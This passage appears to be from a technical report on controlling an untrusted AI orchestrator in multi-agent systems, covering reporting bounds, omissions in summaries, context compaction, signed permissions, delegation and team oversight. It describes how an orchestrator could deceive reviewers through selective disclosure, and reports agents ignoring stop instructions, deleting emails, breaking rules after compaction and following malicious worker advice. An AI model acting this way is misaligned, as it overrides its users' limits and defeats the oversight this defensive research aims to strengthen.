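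Most importantly, the reviewer must have correct information about how the orchestrator reports. If the reviewer treats "ready" as "safe" but the orchestrator writes "ready" for every change, the reviewer will approve all 1,000 changes.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the result once it is known. This helps the sender, because an orchestrator that wasn't held to its rule would always write "ready", and a reviewer who understood this would ignore the reports and approve nothing. They prove that no other form of communication benefits the sender more, provided that the receiver correctly anticipates the sender's behaviour. Nobody can be sure of doing that with an untrusted model, so the bound is useful mainly as a warning about the best case. At a threshold of 50%, half of the approved changes can be unsafe even though the reviewer knows exactly how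 the orchestrator reports.

### When silence counts as bad news

The orchestrator can do less with evidence that is signed. *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, contrasts a sender who commits to a reporting rule before seeing the facts with one who sees the facts and then decides what to disclose. An orchestrator holding a signed note is the second kind of sender. It can pass the note on or withhold it, but it can't change it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed senders like this in 1981. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's summary, such a sender has to tell the truth "but not necessarily the whole truth".

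The main result is that a sceptical reader can force such a sender to disclose everything. Suppose the tester gives each version of the software a signed score, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The orchestrator wants the reviewer to believe that the score is high. If it withholds every score below 60, a reviewer who receives no score will expect it to be about 30, so an orchestrator holding a 50 would do better to show it. If it withholds only scores below 30, the reviewer will expect 15, so it should show a 20. The same reasoning applies to every cutoff, until the only score worth withholding is 0.

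The argument assumes that disclosure itself puts no burden on the orchestrator and that the reviewer knows which results the orchestrator would want to hide. It also assumes the orchestrator is rational, but a Byzantine one may withhold a score of 95 for no reason. The reviewer's scepticism still protects the user in that case, because if the reviewer treats a missing score as 0, withholding a score can stop a release but can't cause one.

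The argument fails if the orchestrator may have nothing to disclose. Suppose the tester sometimes produces no score, perhaps because it ran out of time, and the reviewer can't tell when this has happened. Silence is then weaker evidence, because some silent orchestrators are hiding nothing. Let h be the chance that a score exists, and suppose the orchestrator withholds scores below c. If no score arrives, the reviewer's best estimate of the software's quality is

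[(1 − h) × 50 + h × (c/100) × (c/2)] / [(1 − h) + h × (c/100)],

which averages the cases with no score, where quality is 50 on average, and the cases with a withheld score, where it is c/2. The orchestrator gains by withholding any score below this estimate, so the rule is stable when the estimate equals c. If a score exists 90% of the time, c is about 24. If one exists only half the time, c is about 41, and the orchestrator can hide two scores in five.

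A developer can fix this by having the tester sign a result for every version, even if the result is "no tests run". Every version then has a result to disclose, so the reviewer can again treat silence as bad news.

Being suspicious of omissions works only for items that the reader expects. The user of the payment software can be suspicious of a report with no test score, or of one that doesn't mention refunds if they expected it to. But any report leaves out thousands of facts, and the user can't be suspicious of them all.

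### What honest summaries leave out

Hospitals supply much of the evidence on omissions, because they keep full records and have doctors who can judge what matters. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians to comment on summaries that a tool had written from patients' notes. Across 147 summaries, the physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out that the patient might need a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes. In another, the tool confused moderate with severe narrowing of a heart valve. The physicians still liked the tool overall and made 71 positive comments.

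Some of these gaps have innocent technical causes. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at once, so it sometimes couldn't take in all the notes. It also gave the model the same instructions for emergency doctors and family doctors, who need different facts.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found omissions in 47% of 100 GPT-4 summaries and invented statements in 42%. Some summaries also contained inaccuracies. One described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. Another gave an interim plan as the final one, although the doctors had since decided that the patient could safely go home. An orchestrator would make the same kind of mistake if it reported the reviewer's morning approval but missed the withdrawal that afternoon.

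Newer models still leave things out. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their 25 summaries, and the two clinicians agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of them. The clinicians judged only the ten most likely candidate omissions for each summary, so the total number of omissions is unknown. The study may also overstate the problem, because the researchers didn't include false candidates to check how often the clinicians would accept them.

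People also leave things out when they summarise. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of 70 simulated patient records. They preferred the AI's version in 25 cases, partly because it didn't omit important information.

None of these studies involved a model that was trying to mislead anyone. Because honest models also leave things out, an omission alone is weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose honest summaries of software reviews had a meaningful omission 96% of the time, as the hospital summaries did. Even if a dishonest orchestrator left something out every time, finding an omission would multiply the odds that the orchestrator was dishonest by only 1/0.96, or about 1.04. Investigators would need a pattern, such as omissions that always favour a release.

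A second model could check the summary, but models have been worse at noticing omissions than additions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model scored 71% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. When the documents were changes to program code, no model scored above 40%. Three of the models also looked for inserted lines, and each scored at least 86%. These models are now well over a year old, so their scores are out of date, but the gap between the two tasks is informative. The researchers suggest that a missing line gives the model's attention mechanism nothing to attend to.

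*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 study of clinical notes, reports a similar weakness in models that judge summaries. It cites an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to models. How a developer sets up the check also matters. In one example, a model that gave a single overall verdict passed all three versions of a note, while a procedure that checked one fact at a time found a missing fact, and a physician agreed that it was missing.

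### When an agent condenses its own history

An orchestrator also writes summaries for itself. When its conversation no longer fits in the context window, the harness has a model condense the older part, and the orchestrator continues from the condensed version. Engineers call this compaction. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all work this way. Agents often keep the full history in storage but don't consult it, because doing so is slow and expensive. They estimate that making a fresh summary of an 800,000-token history for a single question would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

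Each summary then becomes part of the input to the next one, so a lost instruction usually stays lost. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent, calls such errors silent and says they compound. Willison quotes an example from Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. Yue had asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the instruction disappeared, and the agent started deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop. The cause isn't completely settled. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files beforehand, but may have missed one.

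Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after their history has been compacted, or condensed. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, then did some ordinary work, and then got a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while they could still see it. After one round of compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases. Chen had three other models judge whether the rule had survived in 81 of the condensed histories, and by majority vote it had survived in 18. The agents broke the rule in none of those 18 cases and in 40% of the other 63.

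Chen deliberately asked for short summaries, so 30% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived, compared with only 23% at 15 words. Repetition also mattered. After four rounds of compaction, the agents broke the rules 78% of the time.

In Chen's tests, how often an agent broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. All three agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and 33% to 93% of the time when DeepSeek or Claude models wrote them. In a hub-and-spoke system, the orchestrator writes the summaries that the workers act on, so a reliable worker offers little protection against a poor summary.

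Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points. They rose by only six points for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. "Wait for the reviewer before releasing" is probably closer to an organisation-specific rule.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed the limits from the agents' condensed history. The agents had legitimate tasks, nobody was attacking them, and they always had a permitted way to finish. They never overstepped the limits when the history kept them, but they took a forbidden action in 87% of runs where the history omitted the limits and such an action was possible. This is higher than Chen's figure partly because the limits were missing every time.

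These losses were also unintentional. The summary was meant to keep the task going, and an old rule looked less useful for that than the current state of the work. But the agents' behaviour depended on what the summary contained, not on why something was missing, so the result is the same if an orchestrator deliberately drops the reviewer's warning when it condenses its history.

A better summariser would help only up to a point. Suppose a history contains 100 test results, each a pass or a failure. If a summary holds fewer than 100 bits, there are fewer possible summaries than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of results, so at least two sets must produce the same summary. A model that has only that summary can't tell which of the two was real. *KVMem* (2026) makes this argument about condensed histories in general.

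Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message one party could send to another who has to answer the same questions. Mathematicians have studied such messages for decades, and their results also apply to summaries. The summary is always at a disadvantage because its author has to finish it before the question arrives.

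They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items. Although they told the service that they would ask only whether particular items were on the list, its answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, did much better in the same space. Few users would need a summary for this, but the result shows that telling a model what to preserve doesn't ensure that it will be preserved. It also follows that a short summary can be complete only for questions chosen in advance.

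### Quotations, originals and required fields

The simplest remedy is for the orchestrator to quote the reviewer. If its report puts the reviewer's words in quotation marks and names the signed note they come from, the harness can check the signature and search the note for the exact words. This shows whether the reviewer wrote them, without any judgement about meaning. The orchestrator could still choose the wrong words to quote, since "the code is well structured" also appears in the note and would pass the same check.

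The harness can therefore attach the signed originals to the report, so that the user can look up anything that seems odd. Kahl and colleagues suggest that doctors may need the same kind of access to source notes. Links make this quicker. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a pilot study, linked key details in summaries for heart-failure patients to the original documents. Doctors who used these summaries often finished their work faster and were no less accurate. But links run from the summary to the source, so they help users check what the summary says more than find what it leaves out. A user who reads a reassuring paragraph may never open the attachment that contradicts it.

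Components could also summarise their own output. If the reviewer signs a one-line version of its page, the harness can print that line word for word above the orchestrator's report. Forty components would add forty lines, which a user can still read, and the orchestrator would not control any of them.

Required fields do more to make a report complete. For the payment software, the developer could require every report to contain the reviewer's verdict, any conditions on release, the number of failed tests and the hash of the code. The harness copies each value from a signed note and blocks any report with an empty field. A field may contain "None" only if the responsible component signed that value. Finding out whether anything important is missing then takes four small checks, and the disclosure argument applies to each field because the reader expects to see it.

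The heart-failure summaries were produced in a similar way. The researchers listed in advance the items that matter for the disease and had the model answer a question about each, instead of asking for a general summary. This method has no field for a problem nobody foresaw. A final field for "anything else that should delay the release", which the reviewer fills in and the harness copies, partly solves this.

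The same approach protects instructions during compaction. Chen had the harness store the rules separately and restore them word for word after each round, which cut violations in the ordinary compaction tests to zero. The rules took up only about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for compaction, also carries the system prompt and the original task forward word for word. A warning that arrives halfway through a project gets no such protection by default. In Chen's tests, compaction never led to violations of rules in the system message, but raised violations by 33 to 50 points for rules that arrived as user instructions, stored memories or tool outputs. To protect the reviewer's "do not release", the harness would have to recognise it as a rule, which is much easier if it comes in a marked field than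 if it is a sentence near the end of a page.

### Signatures that survive some edits

Cryptographers have designed signatures that permit particular changes. With a redactable signature, anyone can delete parts of a signed document without invalidating the rest. In a simple version:

1. The reviewer divides its page into parts, such as the verdict, the bug report, the comments on style and a customer's details.
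2. It adds a random number to each part, so that nobody can guess a deleted part from its hash, and then computes the hashes.
3. It signs the list of hashes, together with a statement of which parts nobody may delete.
4. The orchestrator deletes the customer's details but leaves their hash in place.
5. The user's software computes the hashes of the remaining parts, adds the one that the orchestrator left, and checks the signature on the whole list.

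The user can be sure that the remaining parts are genuine, that the verdict is present and that exactly one part is missing. Marking a gap makes it much easier to notice. *AbsenceBench* found that models' scores improved by 35.7% on average when a placeholder replaced each removed line. The method allows deletion but not rewording, so it produces a shortened page, not a summary in the usual sense.

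HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, let the sender of a web message choose which parts to sign, and intermediaries may change the rest. The reviewer could sign its verdict and the hash of the code this way and leave the formatting unsigned. The user's software would have to show clearly which parts the signature covers.

Neither method lets an intermediary rewrite a protected sentence. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes instead to record each rewrite. AEX is an extension for the interfaces through which programs call language models, and Guan has built a prototype. Applied to the reviewer's page, it would work roughly like this:

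1. The reviewer signs a receipt containing c₀, the hash of its original page.
2. A component that rewrites the page signs a receipt saying that it turned the text with hash c₀ into a text with hash c₁.
3. Each later rewriter adds a receipt of the same kind, so the chain runs from c₀ to cₙ.
4. The user's software checks every signature, checks that each receipt starts from the hash where the last one ended, and compares cₙ with the text that it received.

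AEX can also record that a field was absent from a request. A sender can list the fields it wants to protect, and an intermediary can't then add a missing one unnoticed. In the payment system, this would expose an orchestrator that added an "approved by" line to a request that had none.

Guan says explicitly that a valid chain doesn't show that a rewrite was correct or reasonable. AEX is meant for intermediaries that the user already trusts, such as a filter that removes customers' names. If an untrusted orchestrator changes "do not release until the refund bug is fixed" to "the reviewer had a comment about refunds", it can sign an accurate receipt for the change, and every check will succeed.

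The receipts still help an investigator find where a warning disappeared. If three components rewrote the reviewer's page in turn, the investigator can compare the text before and after each step and identify which component removed the warning. But the chain contains only hashes, so this works only if somebody other than the orchestrator kept the texts.

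## Dividing the work and granting permissions

The orchestrator assigns the work before it has any results to summarise. For each subtask, it chooses a worker, what that worker sees and what that worker may do. In the payment system, it might assign the refund checks to the tester, send the tester the checkout code, and let the tester run programs on a test server but not on the live servers.

One assignment usually determines which worker does a job, what information it gets and what it is permitted to do. Developers should keep these choices separate because some are much easier to check than others. Ordinary software can check permissions each time a worker tries to act and get a yes-or-no answer, so the firm guarantees are mostly about permissions. No similar test shows whether the worker was the right one for the job. Checking whether it got enough information is as hard as checking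 whether a summary is complete.

### The confused deputy

Removing the orchestrator's own permissions achieves little if the orchestrator can still instruct components that have them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this problem arose at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a protected directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

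The customer had no permission to change the billing file, and the compiler's own work did not require it. The compiler was a deputy, acting for the customer but using the company's permission. In Hardy's words, it "serves two masters", and it could not indicate whose authority it was using for a particular request.

The obvious repairs didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because customers often had good reasons to ask for that. Blocking the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. The engineers added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. At one point, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

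The release program in the payment system is a deputy too, because it acts on the orchestrator's command and can change the live servers, which the orchestrator can't. The coder is also a deputy if it can write to all the shop's files. If the orchestrator tells it to save its notes in a file that happens to hold the refund rates, a trusted coder may well overwrite the rates, because it follows its instructions.

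Let Pᵢ be the set of actions that component i may take. If n components all do what the orchestrator asks, the orchestrator can bring about anything in

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ,

even if it has no permissions itself. A developer who wants to know what an orchestrator could do therefore has to add up the permissions of everything it can instruct. This total can be large. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, a guide for the cloud provider's customers, lists as a common mistake permissions that let anyone in an account start, stop or modify any workflow in it.

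### Permission that travels with the request

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to something that also carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and the company would separately give it a capability for the statistics file. A customer without access to the billing file can't pass on a capability for it, so the compiler can't overwrite the bills on that customer's behalf, and it doesn't have to check anything or recognise any names.

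Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. Capabilities replaced so many special mechanisms that the systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on lists of who may use what, although the engineers had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage.

In a capability system, an orchestrator that tells a worker, "save your notes here" must also send permission to write there, and it can only send permission it has. If an honest worker uses only the permission that came with the request, then rather than being able to use the worker for everything the worker may do, the orchestrator can use it only for what the user has allowed the orchestrator to do.

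When capabilities travel between computers, the recipients need to know that nobody forged them. The holder also needs a way to pass on less than it has. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, in *Macaroons*, presented a method for both in 2014. It relies on a keyed hash, HMAC(k, m), a short code that only somebody with the secret key k can compute for the message m. In the payment system, it would work as follows:

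1. The release program picks a random number n and uses its secret key K to compute s₀ = HMAC(K, n). Together, n and s₀ form a macaroon that permits any release.
2. It adds a limit c₁, "instalment code only", and replaces s₀ with s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It gives this version to the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator wants to pass on less, so it adds a limit c₂, "today only", replaces s₁ with s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) and gives the result to a worker.
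4. The worker sends n, c₁, c₂ and s₂ with its request. The release program starts from K, recomputes the chain, compares the result with s₂ and checks that the request satisfies both limits.

Each code serves as the key for the next, so any holder can add a limit. To remove c₁, the orchestrator would need s₀, which it never received and can't work out from s₁. Adding a looser limit doesn't widen the permission, because all the limits must hold. If the release program has already written "today only", the permission is still valid only today even if the orchestrator adds "this week".

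A limit can also require another party's agreement, such as "only if the reviewer approves this version". The worker must then get a second macaroon from the reviewer, which may be valid for only minutes or seconds. In Birgisson and colleagues' design, the worker ties the second macaroon to the first before sending them, so that a dishonest recipient can't use the reviewer's macaroon in its own request. An orchestrator that carries the reviewer's macaroon can block the release by discarding it.

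Macaroons have two drawbacks when an untrusted model relays them. First, only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because the key needed for checking would also let its holder rewrite the limits, so the user can't verify what permission a worker received. Second, anyone with a copy can use it within its limits, and the orchestrator could give a copy of any macaroon it carries to a different worker. Digital signatures avoid both problems, since anyone can check them and a signed permission can name the key of the one component that may use it.

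### A signed limit on a release

Suppose the user wants to try the instalment feature on a few customers before offering it to everyone. The user, the orchestrator and the tester each have a signing key, and the release program got the user's public key from the user.

1. The user signs a grant G₀: "The orchestrator may release the instalment code to at most 1,000 customers before Friday, and only in versions that the reviewer has approved." The grant includes the orchestrator's public key.
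2. The orchestrator wants the tester to run a smaller trial, so it signs a grant G₁: "The tester may release it to at most 50 customers today." This grant includes the tester's public key.
3. The tester signs a request to release the code with a given hash to 40 customers. It attaches both grants and the reviewer's signed approval of that hash.
4. The release program checks that the user signed G₀, that the key in G₀ signed G₁ and that the key in G₁ signed the request. It then compares the request with every limit in both grants.

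Let Aᵢ be the set of requests that grant Gᵢ allows. With grants up to Gₙ, the release program accepts only requests in

A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ,

which can't contain anything outside A₀. If the orchestrator writes "at most 5,000 customers" in G₁, a request for 2,000 meets that limit but fails the user's. If G₁ doesn't mention the reviewer, the condition in G₀ still applies. The orchestrator can narrow the user's permission but can't widen it, and nobody has to judge its motives.

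The release program has to keep a running total for G₀ that covers every grant derived from it, because checking each request separately isn't enough. For example, the orchestrator could sign grants for ten workers with a limit of 1,000 customers each. No single request would break the user's limit, but the feature could reach 10,000 customers.

This limits the damage. If a wrong refund costs the shop at most $60 per customer, the shop can't lose more than $60,000 in the trial, whatever the orchestrator does. Within that limit, the orchestrator can still choose, for example, the worst version that the reviewer approved or the busiest hour of the week.

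Narrowing a component's permissions can cause harm. If the orchestrator gives the tester so little access that it can't open the refund code, the tester won't find the refund bug, even though nobody exceeded a permission. A component that checks other components' work therefore needs a minimum level of access as well as a maximum. The user or the harness should grant that minimum directly.

### Mandates for agents that shop

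Payment companies face nearly the same problem when people let agents buy things for them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* represents the user's permission as a signed mandate. The specification classes an agent as "a potential attacker" and requires deterministic code, not a language model, to do all the checking.

If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. If not, they sign an "open" mandate in advance, containing limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates together. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can cover the amount, payee, payment method, date and total budget. In one example, the user allows up to $200 at a single merchant within an hour, and the agent makes a $199 payment under that mandate.

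The checking rules in AP2's *Agent Authorization* resemble those in the release example. The verifier compares the purchase with every limit in every open mandate in the chain, and must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. Old software therefore refuses a purchase that is subject to a new kind of limit, which it might otherwise have ignored.

The agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. The user sees and approves the draft on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. If the agent's provider signs for the user, the provider must prevent the agent from accessing the signing key. The agent therefore can't alter what the user approved, but it can propose wider limits than the task needs, and a user in a hurry may accept them. In the payment system, the developer could reduce this risk by using a standard form with low limits already filled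 in and letting the orchestrator propose only lower ones.

One of AP2's rules relies on the agent's honesty. To prevent several purchases under the same mandate, the specification forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the verifier rejected the previous attempt. An untrusted agent might do so anyway, so whoever releases the money should keep its own record of used mandates. Enforcing a budget also requires a record, because the verifier has to add the new amount to what the agent has already spent. A merchant knows only about its own sales, so the company that supplies the payment details can usually keep track better.

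AP2 does not cover passing part of a mandate to another agent, which is the step that matters most for an orchestrator. Several proposals from 2026 would fill this gap. *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026) extends the credential format that AP2 uses so that a holder can delegate further. Other proposals build on OAuth, the system that lets people give one app access to their account with another. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a program sign over a restricted part of its permission to another program without contacting the server that issued the permission. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, point out that the existing standard records who acted at each step but not what limits applied. The server also writes this record without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated.

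Standards for these grants are not settled. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the working group responsible for OAuth did not take on agents that act for users until June 2026, and counts several dozen individual drafts on parts of the problem. EMVCo, the technical body behind the standards for chip cards, is working on a framework that would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the customer authorised the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A developer who controls the whole payment system can build the release example now with ordinary signatures, but can't expect another company's software to interpret the grants.

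### When choosing a worker also gives it power

Even when a user sets a limit, the orchestrator still decides which worker gets a permission. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied how orchestrators make this decision and found that they tend to hand over the power to act together with a role and the work.

The researchers ran 1,890 tasks on 16 combinations of orchestrating model and harness, which gave 27,826 valid runs. Each task had an orchestrator and four workers. One worker had a risky private goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator couldn't change any files itself, so every change went through a worker it had authorised. They recorded who received the work, who checked it, whose advice the orchestrator adopted and who carried it out.

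The orchestrator was not the adversary here, so the results show that ordinary orchestrators distribute power badly. When another worker's answer contradicted the risky worker's, the orchestrator still adopted the risky worker's advice or let it act in 72.0% of cases on average, with individual systems ranging from 48.0% to 100%. These percentages exclude the many runs in which no contradicting evidence arrived.

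Worker labels had a large effect on whose answers the orchestrator obtained. Each label gave the model the worker supposedly ran on and whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator obtained the risky worker's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that worker's answer determined the action rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the examples Mao and colleagues give, the mix of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

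Consulting more workers gave limited protection. When the orchestrator had to ask all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The timing of corrections mattered more. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a worker had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

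The researchers tested three remedies on one orchestrating model, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses. Hiding the labels worked most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements, although the harm left at the end of a task rose slightly in two harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine increased this harm in all three harnesses. A genuine label shows which model gave the advice but not whether the advice is safe, and the orchestrator seems to have relied more on advice whose label was proven genuine.

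Requiring a check before any change helped in two of the harnesses, but in the third, OpenClaw, it made six of eight measurements worse. Safer answers reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks there, so the check rarely had one to use. The check also raised the average time per task in the OpenCode harness from 153 to 341 seconds.

With an untrusted orchestrator, a better approach is to make permissions independent of its choice of worker. The developer can attach them to the type of subtask and have the harness enforce them. For example, any worker testing code could read all of it and use the test server, but no worker writing code could release it. A bad choice of worker could still lead to bad work, but it couldn't give that worker extra permissions. The harness can also forbid workers to check their own work. Mao and colleagues recorded workers doing this in 3,712 runs, about 13%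 of the total.

### What a team of honest agents overlooked

Even when every worker has suitable permissions, the team may produce something unsafe because nobody is responsible for the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues measured this by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. None of the agents was adversarial, they all worked towards the same goal, and every model had been through its developer's safety training.

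The main job was to build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the classifier on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient.

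No classifier could both catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. To catch 27 cases, it had to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. At an average of $1,000, it could treat at most 14 people and would miss at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals, so they had to decide how far to lower the safety score, which was the share of sepsis cases caught, to save money.

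In the team, a project manager read the task, split it into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The coders could not communicate with one another, and the manager coordinated them only through the initial instructions. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's safety score was about 59 points lower than the single agent's, meaning the team missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

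More capable models therefore had larger gaps on this task, but the pattern didn't hold on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves on its own, or from how a team of the same models did on another task.

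Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete classifier on real data, noticed it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents that saw the harm ignored it, explained it away or said fixing it was another agent's job.

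Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points. This doesn't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them. On the recommender task, the same comparison explained only 16% of the difference, so diffusion of responsibility explains the gap well only on the first task.

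Each coder's behaviour was reasonable on its own. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that rewrites other agents' modules without being asked can also do damage. Even a worker that is willing to act may not recognise that a task is harmful if it sees only part of it.

### Who writes the rules and appoints the lead

The researchers tried many remedies. Requiring another agent to approve each coder's work before it counted as finished did not reliably help, whether the approver was a separate reviewer, a fellow coder or the manager. Telling these reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system made little difference. If the orchestrator were untrusted, they would also see only what it sent them. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, or that they must report concerns to the manager, was no more reliable. A group chat helped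 Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat on the sepsis task.

Two other remedies worked better. In one, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing the work, and every coder received it. In the other, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file in it. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the plain team, in percentage points, across all five models.

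| Arrangement | Sepsis classifier | News recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the recommender could be due to chance. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy overall, although it left a gap of 8 points on the recommender with Opus 4.6. The lead seems to work by making the team more likely to test the whole system and repair it, while the document didn't change how often anyone tested and probably just made the coders more cautious. Higher safety scores came with higher treatment costs, because the goals of safety and low cost conflict.

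In the study, an honest manager wrote the document and chose the lead. An untrusted manager can't have either job, because it might leave out the requirement that matters or appoint a coder that is bad at finding problems. In the payment system, the user or the developer would have to write the safety requirements, and the harness would deliver them word for word to every worker. The developer would also name the lead in the system's settings, where the orchestrator can't change it.

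The lead also needs to see the finished system without relying on the orchestrator. This was easy in the experiments because all the agents shared one set of files and could run the complete classifier. The lead's objections need their own path too, since the missing-path theorem applies to them as much as to the reviewer's "hold".

A third set of experiments came closer to this arrangement. Teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on this task, teams with such a lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. Another model did the scoring. All the agents in the study were Claude models, so the result may not carry over to other models.

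The lead's power to change any file conflicts with the advice to keep permissions narrow, and the orchestrator might misdirect the lead into misusing that power. The developer could instead let the lead read everything, run the whole system and block a release, but not edit other workers' code. This would probably preserve most of the benefit if the main problem is that nobody tests the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only a lead that could also make repairs. On the sepsis task, attempts to fix a problem were associated with higher scores, but noticing a problem without fixing it was not.

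## Trusted reviewers who see only what the orchestrator sends

A reviewer that can block a release still has to know what the user wanted. Suppose the user of the payment system wrote that customers who cancel should get back only the instalments they have paid. The coder's version refunds the full price. The orchestrator sends the reviewer the real code with a note saying that the shop gives full refunds as a goodwill gesture. The code matches the note, so the reviewer approves it.

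At another shop that really had this policy, an honest orchestrator would have sent the same code and note, and the reviewer would have been right to approve the code. A more careful or intelligent reviewer would have had no more information.

### Why a better reviewer can't replace missing evidence

The general argument has three premises:

1. The reviewer's verdict depends only on its instructions, its general knowledge and what it receives about the case.
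2. Everything it receives about the case comes through the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator can send the same material in a safe case and an unsafe one.

The reviewer therefore treats the two cases alike, just as the lieutenant in the three-general case has to act the same way whichever of the other two is the traitor. None of the premises depends on the reviewer's ability, so the conclusion holds for a small model, the strongest model and a person.

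Suppose the reviewer approves such material with probability a. It then wrongly rejects the safe case with probability 1 − a and wrongly approves the unsafe case with probability a. These two error probabilities add up to 1 for every reviewer, including one that tosses a coin.

Often the material in the two cases is similar but not identical. Take any set of possible material, and compare the chance that the reviewer receives something from that set in an unsafe case with the chance in a safe case. Let d be the largest such difference. A reviewer in effect chooses a set of material to reject, so

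(share of unsafe cases rejected) − (share of safe cases rejected) ≤ d.

If d is 10% and the shop can accept losing 5% of safe changes, no reviewer can catch more than 15% of the unsafe ones. A better reviewer may get closer to this limit, but raising it requires better evidence. The persuasion bound applies to a milder case, where the reviewer knows the orchestrator's reporting rule.

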